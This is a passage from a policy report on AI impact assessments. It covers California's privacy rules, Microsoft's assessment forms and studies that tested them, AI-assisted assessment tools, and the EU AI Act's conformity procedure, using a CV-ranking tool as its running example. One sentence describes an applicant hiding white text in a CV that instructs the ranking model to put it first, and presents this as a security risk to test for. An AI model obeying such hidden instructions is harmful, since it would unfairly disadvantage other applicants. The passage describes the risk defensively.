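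California requires "risk assessments" under privacy regulations that took effect in January 2026. They apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, including those that use automated technology for significant decisions about jobs, credit, housing, education or health care. The business itself must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits of processing their data. The regulations' stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing if the risks outweigh the benefits, which links the assessment's findings to a decision about the processing more closely than OMB's rule does.

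A business must assess a new activity before starting it, and has until the end of 2027 to assess activities that were already under way. The first filings to the state's privacy agency are due in April 2028. These contain summary information and an executive's attestation, and the agency can demand the full assessments.

Business groups persuaded California to narrow the rules significantly during drafting. Early versions covered technology that substantially helped a person decide, but the final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Supporters of the broader wording feared that companies would escape the rules by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends. The final text partly addresses this concern by requiring that the person know how to interpret the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority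 to change the decision.

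## Company assessment forms and the experiments on them

Microsoft's teams must complete its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* for every AI system they build, even when no law requires it. The company developed the form over several years and published it in June 2022, after removing internal links and examples. Unlike a public body that buys its AI, Microsoft's teams control the design of their systems, so they can often fix a fault themselves. Researchers have also run experiments on this form and several others, so company-style forms are the best place to look for comparisons between people who had a particular kind of help and people who did not.

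### What a team fills in

The form has five sections. The table applies them to the applicant-ranking tool, as if its vendor used Microsoft's form.

| Section | What the team describes | Example entry for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System information | Purpose, features, countries, languages, release dates and intended uses | Ranks applicants for office jobs by comparing their CVs with past hires |
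| 2. Intended uses | Whether the system suits the task, whom it may help or harm, fairness between groups, and the role of humans | Parents and carers with career gaps may rank too low |
| 3. Adverse impact | Known limitations, likely failures, misuse and uses to avoid | A recruiter may reject everyone below the top 50 unread |
| 4. Data requirements | The data the system needs, and whether existing data sets are suitable | Few past hires had career gaps |
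| 5. Summary of impact | All the harms, first ideas for mitigation, and sign-off | Remove career gaps from the inputs and test the new ranking |

A team repeats the second section for each intended use, because the same model can affect different people in each one. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) illustrates this with an invented system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital. Staff would use the predictions to allocate beds, and administrators would use them to schedule nurses' shifts. The example also lists two "unsupported" uses, which the team can foresee but is not designing or testing the system for. Insurers might refuse to pay for stays longer than predicted, and staff might turn patients away when the system predicts a full ward.

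Teams could label a harmful use "unsupported" to avoid addressing it. Applying the label takes little effort and does not stop a customer from trying the use, unless the team also blocks it in the software or prohibits it in the contract. The guide partly guards against this by telling teams to check every use they can think of, including unsupported ones, against the triggers for closer review.

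In the last section, the team decides which of the 17 goals in Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, apply to its system. Nine apply to every system, including those on data governance and human oversight. Others are conditional. For example, one fairness goal applies to systems that affect access to jobs, loans or housing, so it would cover the ranking tool. The team must meet the requirements of each applicable goal during development and explain any decision that a conditional goal does not apply.

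### Who reviews the form

The team names its reviewers on the first page. At a minimum, the product manager must verify that the assessment is complete, and reviewers confirm that people with different expertise contributed. Neither check assesses whether the harms are acceptable. Before development begins, the team must also obtain any approvals that its part of the company requires. The team updates the form at least once a year, when it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

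Some systems get a closer look. The team must report a system to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI if its use or misuse could:

- affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to work, credit or health care;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury; or
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

The ranking tool clearly meets the first condition. A single "yes" is enough, and the team cannot offset it by adding safeguards, although a Canadian department can sometimes offset its score that way. The office also keeps a list of restricted uses, which have their own rules. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* requires teams to check their systems against both definitions every year. The weakness is that the team itself decides whether the answer is "yes".

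Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a case in which an employee submitted three proposed uses of face recognition for this review. A "Responsible AI Champ" works with the office to gather the facts, assess the effects on people and look for guidance from similar past cases. If they find none, or the case needs more expertise, the champ takes it to a working group of the Aether Committee, an internal committee on AI ethics. Past cases give reviewers some idea of what is good enough, which participants in the Dutch pilots lacked. But outsiders who cannot read those cases cannot tell how strict the standard is.

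This description of the procedure comes from the company itself and does not show how often the procedure changes products. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many systems the reviewers approved unchanged, sent back or refused, and what the teams would otherwise have released.

One completed form is public under New Zealand's freedom of information law. In *Microsoft Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*, Whitman, Atkinson and Garland assessed GovGPT, a pilot chatbot for government information whose planned stages ran from July to December 2024. They named a head of AI and a senior lawyer as reviewers, which goes beyond Microsoft's minimum. Outsiders could compare this form with the finished chatbot, but they cannot do the same for Microsoft's products unless the company publishes its completed forms.

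Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a different form, is more directly linked to engineering because its stated purpose includes producing "backlog items", the entries on a development team's to-do list. Development teams usually record when they add such an item and how they resolve it, so a company could count how many items from its assessments led to a change in the software and how many its developers closed without doing anything. The template also states that an assessment cannot certify a system as completely safe or fair.

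### The international standard

ISO/IEC 42005, the 2025 international standard on AI impact assessment, covers much the same ground as Microsoft's form. It is guidance, so an organisation can adopt as much of it as it likes. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires organisations to assess what their AI systems could do to individuals and societies (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024, *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*). Neither standard can supply an equivalent of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which can impose extra requirements on a team, so each organisation has to create that authority itself.

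Wei and Chen (2026), in *Automated Quantitative Impact Assessment Framework for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, object that the two standards set out procedures but no quantitative methods. They propose measuring seven properties, including fairness, privacy, robustness and data quality, and demonstrate this on one text classification task. For the ranking tool, instead of noting that people with career gaps may rank too low, developers could measure the difference in rank and then try to reduce it. However, someone has to think of career gaps before anyone can measure their effect, and the open questions in an impact assessment are meant to prompt that thinking.

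### Trying forms on students and interns

Researchers had proposed 38 methods of AI impact assessment by 2021 but have rarely published evaluations of them, according to Bogucka and colleagues. The experiments below measured what participants wrote, how others rated it, and how participants felt. None followed a product to release, so none could show a lasting change in a real design.

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested three forms on 38 university students in a single 80-minute online class. Each team of three or four completed Microsoft's form, Canada's scored questionnaire or a form from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. The students imagined working for a firm whose AI could hold realistic video conversations. Half the teams assessed this AI as a general-purpose product, and the others as a tool for first-round job interviews.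 Students in each team played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of the users. The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise.

Half the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for the product. On a five-point scale, average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. The students also came to see machine learning experts as slightly more responsible for dealing with harms. These changes are weak evidence that the forms had an effect, because Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and every student used a form. An hour of discussion without one might have changed their views just as much.

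The differences between the forms are more informative. Five students who had used Microsoft's form, which has a question about stereotyping, newly listed stereotyping among their top concerns, and no other students did. Several students became concerned about children after using the US form, the only one with a question about people under 18. General discussion would be unlikely to produce this pattern, although the five students may have come from only two teams. The pattern suggests that a question on a form can make people notice a harm, and that they may overlook harms the form omits.

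Students found the forms more helpful for identifying problems than for solving them. One called Microsoft's form "not very helpful in suggestions for mitigation". Another noticed that Canada's form gives credit for having an in-house procedure without specifying what the procedure must include. Several did not understand the score from Canada's form, and one wanted to see which alternative answers would lower it. Students assessing the general-purpose product struggled with all three forms, because its harms depended on what customers would use it for.

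Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, tested a 16-question form on real projects. They designed it with help from 25 industry researchers and 16 specialists, then gave it to 15 research interns at a large US technology company for a week. The interns spent an average of 81 minutes on it, and their sets of answers ranged from 147 to 1,312 words.

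All 15 interns said they would recommend the form to others, but eight did not agree that they would use it again, partly because of its length. Twelve said it had convinced them, or further convinced them, to consider the possible harms of their work. As in the classroom, they rated the form lower for helping them mitigate negative effects (3.67 out of 5) than for helping them find those effects (4.07).

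One intern, who was working on technology for blind people, had assumed the project could do no harm. While filling in the form, the intern thought of unintended consequences, and later told the researchers that the design would change to reduce them. This is the closest any of these experiments came to a design change, but the study ended before anyone could check whether the intern followed through. The study also had no comparison group, so a conversation with a supervisor might have had the same effect.

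A specialist in the same project reported a "drastic improvement" in assessments at their organisation after researchers learned that their managers and some executives would read them. This is one person's impression, but a company could test it inexpensively by telling a random half of its teams that a senior manager will read their assessments, then comparing the changes the two groups make.

### Making an assessment easier to read

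An assessment can also fail because the people who should act on it do not read it or cannot follow it. Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs, the telecoms company's research arm, worked on this problem in a 2024 project. Thirteen practitioners and compliance experts compared a new report format with a typical one and found the new one more complete. They gave only their impressions of the report, so the comparison did not test what they could do with it.

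Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, ran a stronger test. They condensed an assessment into a one-page card and recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each person read a card about one supermarket system and a full report about another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

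| Group | Email grade, report | Email grade, card | Time, report | Time, card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The emails improved substantially, with gains in every group. The preferences are less clear. The 65 developers split about 38 to 27 (58%), and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five if developers had no real preference. Some participants also found the card too simple for a complex decision.

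The grading somewhat favoured the card, because emails got high marks for being specific and for drawing on risks, data, benefits and mitigations, which the card sets out at a glance. Because the grade did not depend on whether the recommendation was right, the experiment shows that people can argue better from a short document, but not that they make better decisions. Still, an executive with ten minutes to approve a system needs to find the main risks quickly, and the card links to the full report for the details.

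### Adding AI to the process

Some researchers have tried to help people write assessments by giving them suggestions from a language model. In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that guides people without privacy expertise through a privacy assessment. They randomly assigned 12 of 24 industry practitioners to an AI-assisted version of the tool and the other 12 to a plain document with the same steps. Each person assessed one of two imaginary products, either an AI that summarises meetings or a social media feature that chooses who sees a post. They had 25 minutes to describe three risks and 15 to plan mitigations.

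Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results from 1 to 6 without knowing which version each person had used.

| What the experts rated | With AI | Plain document |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the risks | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| Severity of the risks | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| Whether the plan addresses the risks | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| Practicality of the plan | 4.42 | 3.42 |

The AI-assisted group did about a point better on each measure. Some of its advantage in describing risks may reflect the model's writing, because the tool offered ready-made descriptions and participants sometimes used them unchanged. The mitigation plans are better evidence that the AI improved people's own work, because the tool supplied only questions at that stage, such as how to let users limit or delete the data collected about them, and participants had to write the answers. However, the AI-assisted group started with better descriptions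 of the risks, which may account for part of the difference in the plans.

Practitioners were poor judges of their own plans. Across both groups, they considered their plans effective for 78% of the risks, while the experts' average rating for effectiveness was 3.86, between "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree". The two groups also found their versions of the form almost equally usable, although the experts rated the results very differently, so a company that evaluated its form with a satisfaction survey would have missed that difference.

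Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested AI assistance in group brainstorming. In ten workshops, 54 people brainstormed the benefits and risks of either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating kidney transplants, and ways to mitigate the risks. Half of the groups had an AI assistant. Some groups used a "futures wheel", writing down the consequences of a technology and then the consequences of those. Others used "empathy mapping", imagining what a particular person affected by the system would see, hear, think and feel. For the chatbot, some groups had no set method, and the researchers found that the two structured methods worked clearly better.

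| Ideas listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, no AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| **Total** | **242** | **163** | **138** | **98** |

Groups with AI listed 48% more ideas about the chatbot. For the kidney system, the paper's text gives an increase of 22%, but that figure matches the benefits alone, and the totals in the table imply 41%. The number of risks rose by only 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system. Half of the extra ideas about the chatbot were benefits, which are less useful to a team that already believes in its product. Groups with AI also listed twice as many mitigations for the kidney system, which is the most promising result because users of ordinary forms complained of too little help with mitigations.

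Raters who worked in law or AI engineering scored each idea. The chatbot's risks scored higher with AI than without it for plausibility (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and severity (3.56 against 3.30), but their novelty hardly changed. For the kidney system, most scores were about the same with and without AI, though with AI the mitigations seemed slightly more effective and the risks more specific to the system.

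The design implies only one workshop for each combination of product, method and AI help, so the chatbot had three groups with AI and three without, and the kidney system had two of each. One unusually talkative group could therefore account for much of a difference in the number of ideas. The participants were also strangers to one another, without the manager and launch date that a product team has.

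### Help with thinking, or a substitute for it

If reviewers need a complete list of risks, an AI's suggestion is as good as a person's. A list that includes career gaps because an AI suggested them protects job applicants better than a list that omits them. But an assessment is also supposed to teach developers about the harm their system could do. A developer who has worked out why career gaps matter is more likely to notice later that the hiring model can infer them from employment dates. One who copied the risk from an AI's suggestions may remove the gaps from the inputs and think the problem is solved.

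The workshops give some support to both views. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. Groups mostly used it when they ran out of ideas or time, and several participants wanted to think for themselves first. But one admitted that people became "less critical of what the tool said" under time pressure, which is common in companies. Govers and colleagues also observed that the risks people thought of themselves were more often about society and the long term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could do. A team that let the AI write the whole list might miss the social and long-term risks that developers already tend to overlook.

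How the AI offers help seems to matter. In earlier workshops, participants found an assistant that volunteered ideas every few minutes intrusive and "patronising". They preferred one that gave hints when asked, and were happiest to let the AI sort and group their notes. A participant in the Privy study suggested that the tool hide its suggestions until users had written down their own. This seems sensible because it preserves independent thinking and still lets the AI catch what people missed, but neither study tested it.

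Neither study tested what participants had learned. Researchers could test this by asking them to assess a second product without AI, or to explain the risks they had identified to a reviewer a week later. Both experiments also used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that is far behind the best models of late 2026. A newer model would probably make better suggestions on a specialised subject such as kidney allocation. That would strengthen the case for using AI, but it would also make people more tempted to accept the suggestions without thinking.

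AI help can also change how people feel about the product. In the chatbot workshops, people in groups with AI felt more confident about assessing risks (3.80 against 3.03 out of 5) and less anxious. They were also more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend (2.74 against 1.97). This may have been justified, since they had listed more mitigations. But those mitigations existed only as notes on a digital whiteboard, and a team that already feels reassured has less motivation to build them.

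Even a good assessment has to reach someone with the power to act on it. One participant in the Privy study said developers can point out privacy risks, but leadership decides whether to fix them or release the feature anyway. Another thought developers probably wouldn't send such reports to leadership, for fear of getting into trouble over what they had missed.

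## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

When developers find a fault while filling in a company form, their managers usually decide what to do about it. The EU's AI Act will give those managers less freedom. Once its rules apply, a provider may not sell a high-risk AI system in the EU, or put it into service there, until it has shown that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of hiring tools carry out this check themselves, through a procedure called internal control.

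Suppose the vendor of the applicant-ranking tool plans to launch it in early 2028, shortly after the rules for hiring tools start to apply on 2 December 2027.

### Deciding whether the tool is high-risk

The vendor first classifies its tool. Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The classification depends on the tool's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act, defines this as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The vendor therefore can't call the tool a filing aid in the manual while advertising it to recruiters for finding the best candidates.

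A provider can declare a system on the list exempt if the system does one of four limited jobs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, explain them. The hiring examples here are illustrations:

- a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as tidying the wording of an interview report;
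- detecting patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them; or
- a preparatory task, such as indexing application files for a recruiter.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. The ranking tool does this, so the vendor cannot exempt it. The draft guidelines also exclude scoring and ranking from the "narrow procedural task" category.

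Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to review the output. The US Office of Personnel Management takes nearly the opposite view of federal hiring, where an official's independent review can take a tool out of the high-impact category. Under the draft, the Commission would also treat the tool as a single high-risk system if the vendor split it into one program that extracts facts from CVs and another that scores them.

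The provider alone decides whether the exemption applies, before any authority reviews the decision. It must document its reasoning, show it to an authority on request, and register the exempt system in an EU database. Under the 2026 amendment to the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the database entry must still name the condition the provider relies on, but no longer has to summarise why it applies. This saves little work, because the provider must write the full reasoning anyway, and it makes a doubtful exemption harder for outsiders to spot.

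### The requirements and the work they demand

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set the requirements for the system itself.

| Requirement | Engineering work on the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify how the tool could harm applicants, change the design to reduce the harm, and test the result against thresholds set beforehand |
| Data | Trace where the records of past hires came from, find out whom they under-represent, and look for and correct bias |
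| Technical documentation | Record the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model optimises, and the test results |
| Logging | Make the software record its operation automatically, for example the model version and the ranking for each vacancy |
| Instructions for employers | Measure and state the tool's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups |
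| Human oversight | Build an interface in which a recruiter can interpret the ranking, override it and stop the tool |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | Test the tool on messy and hostile inputs, and protect the model and its training data from tampering |

Under the article on risk management, the vendor must first eliminate or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give employers information and, where appropriate, training. If the tool marks down people with career gaps and the developers could retrain the model, a warning in the manual is not enough. The vendor must also consider misuse it can reasonably foresee, which would include a recruiter reading only the first page of the list.

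Testing for bias can require sensitive data, which EU law protects especially strictly. For example, the vendor may need health data to find out whether the tool marks down people who took time off because of illness. The amended Act lets the vendor use such data only if no other data, including synthetic data, would work. The vendor must secure the data, restrict and document access to them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. This permission already applies, so vendors can start testing before the 2027 deadline. Data on sex and age are not in the specially protected category, so vendors don't need this permission to test for gaps between men and women.

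If a hiring system logs only the top 50 candidates for each vacancy, nobody can later check whether it ranked qualified people with career gaps lower. The vendor therefore has to decide what to record before it knows what complaints will come. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short for a pattern to show up across many vacancies.

The Act's security requirements cover inputs designed to make a model fail. For example, an applicant could hide white text in a CV instructing the model to rank it first, and the developers would have to test for this. The Act also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after launch. If the CV-ranking tool learns from the hires it helped to select, its training data will include few successful people with career gaps, and it may rank such people even lower. Developers could prevent this by training only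 on decisions that recruiters made without seeing the ranking.

These articles list what the vendor must consider but rarely set numerical thresholds. Accuracy must be "appropriate", and the vendor must judge the remaining risk acceptable. A vendor could honestly complete every step and still sell a tool that finds 80% of qualified men and 70% of qualified women, if it judged that gap acceptable. Discrimination law would still apply to the result.

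### Internal control, step by step

The vendor also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its products. For example, a procedure could require that a retrained model pass bias tests and be approved by a named person before release. The system applies to the whole organisation, so it can affect products the vendor has not yet designed.

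Internal control then consists of three checks. The vendor verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets Articles 9 to 15, and verifies that the development process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

The last check is the most likely to catch a false statement. Suppose the developers document that they removed career gaps from the inputs, but an employee who compares the documentation with the code finds that the model still receives employment dates, from which it can infer the gaps. The developers then have to change the model or the documentation, though changing the documentation would not solve the problem if the tool still marks down applicants with career gaps. The procedure does not require this employee to be independent of the development team, so a vendor could let the lead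 developer do all three checks.

If the tool passes, the vendor signs a declaration of conformity and so takes legal responsibility for the tool's compliance. It must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years. It adds the CE mark, in digital form for software, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. The public entry includes the tool's intended purpose, a brief account of its data and logic, the declaration and the instructions for use. The technical documentation stays with the vendor unless an authority asks for it.

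### After the sale

The vendor must keep collecting evidence about how the tool performs in use, so the software needs a way to send back results from employers, such as how often recruiters overrule the ranking. Employers hold the data on who was interviewed and who was hired, so the vendor's contracts should provide for the vendor to receive this data in a form that protects applicants. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

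The vendor must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Under the Act, these include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the tool causes unlawful discrimination, the vendor must normally report it within 15 days of learning of it. The vendor must also correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Osborne Clarke's text defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Adding a feature that scores video interviews would probably qualify, but retraining the ranking model every three months would not if the vendor had planned the retraining from the start and assessed the limits within which the model may change.

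This rule encourages vendors to plan updates in advance, because they can then release them without repeating the procedure. It also encourages them to describe those plans as broadly as possible. A plan to "retrain on new data as needed" would cover almost any update. The first assessment would stay meaningful if the plan allowed retraining only on the same kinds of record, and release only if the result passed the same bias tests.

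### When an outside body does the assessment

The vendor of a hiring tool has no duty to involve a notified body, the outside assessor that some other products need. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* page gives the rules for each type of system:

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, public benefits and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
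| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

When third-party assessment is required for biometric systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, or by EU institutions, a public market surveillance authority carries it out instead of a notified body.

A notified body has powers that nobody has under the internal control procedure. It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can inspect the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it can demand more tests or run its own, and as a last resort it can ask for access to the model. It can refuse a certificate, and if it grants one, it audits the quality management system periodically.

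Harmonised standards can therefore determine who assesses a biometric system. The vendor of the ranking tool assesses itself whether or not the standards exist, so they affect only how easily it can show that it complied.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". The Commission explained in its request to the standards bodies that authorities are to presume the provider's system meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, as far as the standard covers them.

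Following a standard is voluntary, but a vendor that uses its own method must show why it satisfies the law. A vendor that follows the standard is presumed to comply, so an authority that disagrees has to explain what is wrong. Evidence that the tool breaks the law can overcome this presumption. The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so following a standard on logging creates no presumption about bias.

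These standards are late. The Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

The Official Journal published the first reference to a harmonised standard under the AI Act on 14 October 2026. Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, recorded by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, cites EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining such a system in any sector.

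EN 18286 covers how the ranking tool's vendor organises its work. A vendor that follows it can presume that its procedures for testing and releasing models are adequate, but not that the tool treats applicants fairly or keeps detailed enough logs. As of October 2026, the other standards were still in development.

### Two measures of fairness that conflict

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, will matter more to applicants. The standards bodies opened it for public comment in October 2026. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) illustrates a difficulty with the standard, using the example of a CV-screening tool. In the example, 100 applicants wear blue shoes and 100 wear red shoes. Fifty of the blue group are qualified, but only 20 of the red group are.

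One rule is to recommend the same share of each group's applicants. Another is to recommend the same share of each group's qualified applicants. The table uses Napolitano's numbers and assumes that the tool identifies qualified applicants perfectly.

| Rule | Blue recommended | Red recommended | Qualified blue found | Qualified red found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of each group | 30 | 30 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
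| Same share of qualified applicants | 40 | 16 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Under the first rule, the tool passes over 20 qualified blue applicants while recommending 10 unqualified red ones. Under the second, it recommends blue applicants two and a half times as often as red ones. The tool could satisfy both rules by recommending 40 people from each group, but while all 40 blue applicants would be qualified, only 16 of the red ones (40%) would be. Recruiters might soon learn to ignore the tool's recommendations of red applicants.

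The draft standard acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise every measure at once. According to Napolitano, it requires the provider to:

- identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, such as sex, age and disability;
- choose a measure for each risk and justify the choice;
- fix the acceptable margin of error before testing; and
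- record all this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation.

Fixing the margin in advance would have helped Amsterdam, which tested its welfare model without one. But a provider could still try several measures informally before writing the bias profile, then choose the one that makes its tool look best. Dated records of all tests, including informal ones, would make this harder.

The draft also treats a system as unacceptable until it is shown to be acceptable. This can make a large difference when there are few data. Suppose the vendor allows a gap of up to five percentage points between the shares of qualified men and women that the tool finds. In a test on 200 qualified men and 200 qualified women, the tool finds about 80% of each, with a gap of two points. With samples this small, the true gap could plausibly be almost nine points, so the tool has not been shown to be acceptable.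 With 2,000 of each, the plausible maximum falls to about four points, and the tool passes. The vendor therefore has to gather enough test data. If the tool were presumed fair, the vendor would benefit from testing too few people to detect a problem.

Providers must test the data and the tool's output, but the draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes. A vendor could therefore comply without learning whether fairer rankings led to fairer hiring. Career gaps are also easy to overlook, because the Charter does not list them. A vendor that compares only men with women may find a small average difference and miss a large one for mothers.

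### What the 2026 amendment changed

The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, postponed both dates less than a week before the first one. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have access to a working regulatory sandbox for AI |
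| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules start for listed uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | They start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Lawmakers postponed the rules because standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and they feared that providers would otherwise face much higher costs. A vendor that designed its own bias tests in 2026 might have had to redo them when the standard came out. But the postponement leaves hiring tools outside these rules for another 16 months, with applicants bearing the risk.

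The amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, use a simplified form for the technical documentation. Small and medium-sized companies can simplify parts of their quality management systems too. The requirements for the AI system itself stay the same, so a small vendor still has to check for bias, though its documentation of this may be shorter.

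Another change helps companies that build on other people's AI. An employer that adapts a general AI system to screen CVs can become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known limitations and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that builds a hiring tool despite such a statement has to carry out the conformity assessment without that help.

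The exemption for existing systems could weaken the rules the most. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of its ranking tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without any conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone. Removing career gaps from the inputs and retraining the model might count as a significant change, in which case a vendor that fixed the fault would have to go through the full procedure. Employers could counter this by refusing to buy tools without a declaration of conformity.

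### Costs and trials

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. The figure is second-hand, and actual costs will vary with what a company already does. A vendor with 200 customers would need to recover roughly €120 to €200 from each. An employer that builds a CV-screening tool only for itself would bear the whole cost, and might buy one instead or continue reading CVs by hand.

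The estimate is weak evidence about benefits because it counts both paperwork and engineering as a "compliance burden". If a vendor already tests for bias and keeps good records, much of the cost is for paperwork and the design may not change at all. A vendor that has never tested its tool may spend most of the money on engineering that it should have done anyway.

Regulatory sandboxes could show which of these is more common. In a sandbox, a provider and an authority agree on a plan to develop and test a system under supervision for a limited time before it goes on the market. The authority then writes an exit report, which the provider can use as evidence in its conformity assessment. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has issued a guideline on how to carry out the assessment. But no published results yet show whether the procedure led any provider in a sandbox to change its design.

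Exit reports could supply this evidence if authorities recorded the design at the start, each problem they or the provider found, and what the provider did about it. Reports are published only if both the provider and the authority agree, so successful projects may be overrepresented. Authorities could at least publish totals, such as how many systems changed before launch and how many providers gave up.

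Researchers could also use the deadline by submitting the same test CVs to tools launched shortly before and shortly after December 2027. If the later tools treated career gaps better, the law might be the reason. The comparison would be imperfect, because vendors that rush to avoid the rules may be less careful to begin with. Testing each vendor's earlier versions as well would help separate the law's effect from existing differences between vendors.

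### Should providers assess themselves?

Napolitano objects that the developers of most high-risk systems decide for themselves whether their systems meet the requirements, even in employment, credit, education and welfare. A vendor has a financial interest in finding that its system complies. Even an honest assessment can be too favourable, because people who have worked on a tool for two years may not see its faults.

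Napolitano's example of undetected bias is how Facebook delivers job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France, women were 93% of the people shown advertisements for preschool teachers but only 6% of those shown advertisements for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found the system discriminatory in 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French decision and argued that its algorithms are designed to reach the people most interested in each advertisement.

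The case shows why a self-assessment might miss discrimination. Meta and the regulators disagreed about whether the pattern was a fault, and a company that regards such a pattern as good service would have no reason to record it as a risk. The case predates the high-risk rules, however, so it does not show that internal control fails.

Defenders of self-assessment reply that the provider knows its system best and can correct it during development, while an outside assessor usually arrives near the end. According to the Act's preamble, professional certifiers have most of their experience in product safety, so it is appropriate to limit their role in other areas, at least at first. Defenders add that an inexperienced certifier could delay useful products and still miss the bias. Market surveillance authorities can also demand the documentation, test a system and order it off the market, and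 providers that breach their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Much therefore depends on how often authorities check. Suppose a vendor would have to spend €100,000 to correct a fault in its tool, and would be fined €2 million if an authority discovered the fault. A vendor interested only in money would ignore the fault if it thought the chance of discovery was below 5%. Because the documentation is not public, applicants and journalists can do little to raise that chance except test the tool from outside.

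The objection to self-assessment is strongest for tools that affect many people who each see only their own result. A rejected applicant doesn't know how the tool ranked others and has little reason to complain, so the authority may never hear of the problem. For these tools, inspecting a small random sample of declarations each year would strengthen self-assessment considerably, without requiring enough notified bodies to examine every product. It would also produce the first independent figures on how often providers' conclusions are right.

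### Should standards bodies settle questions of rights?
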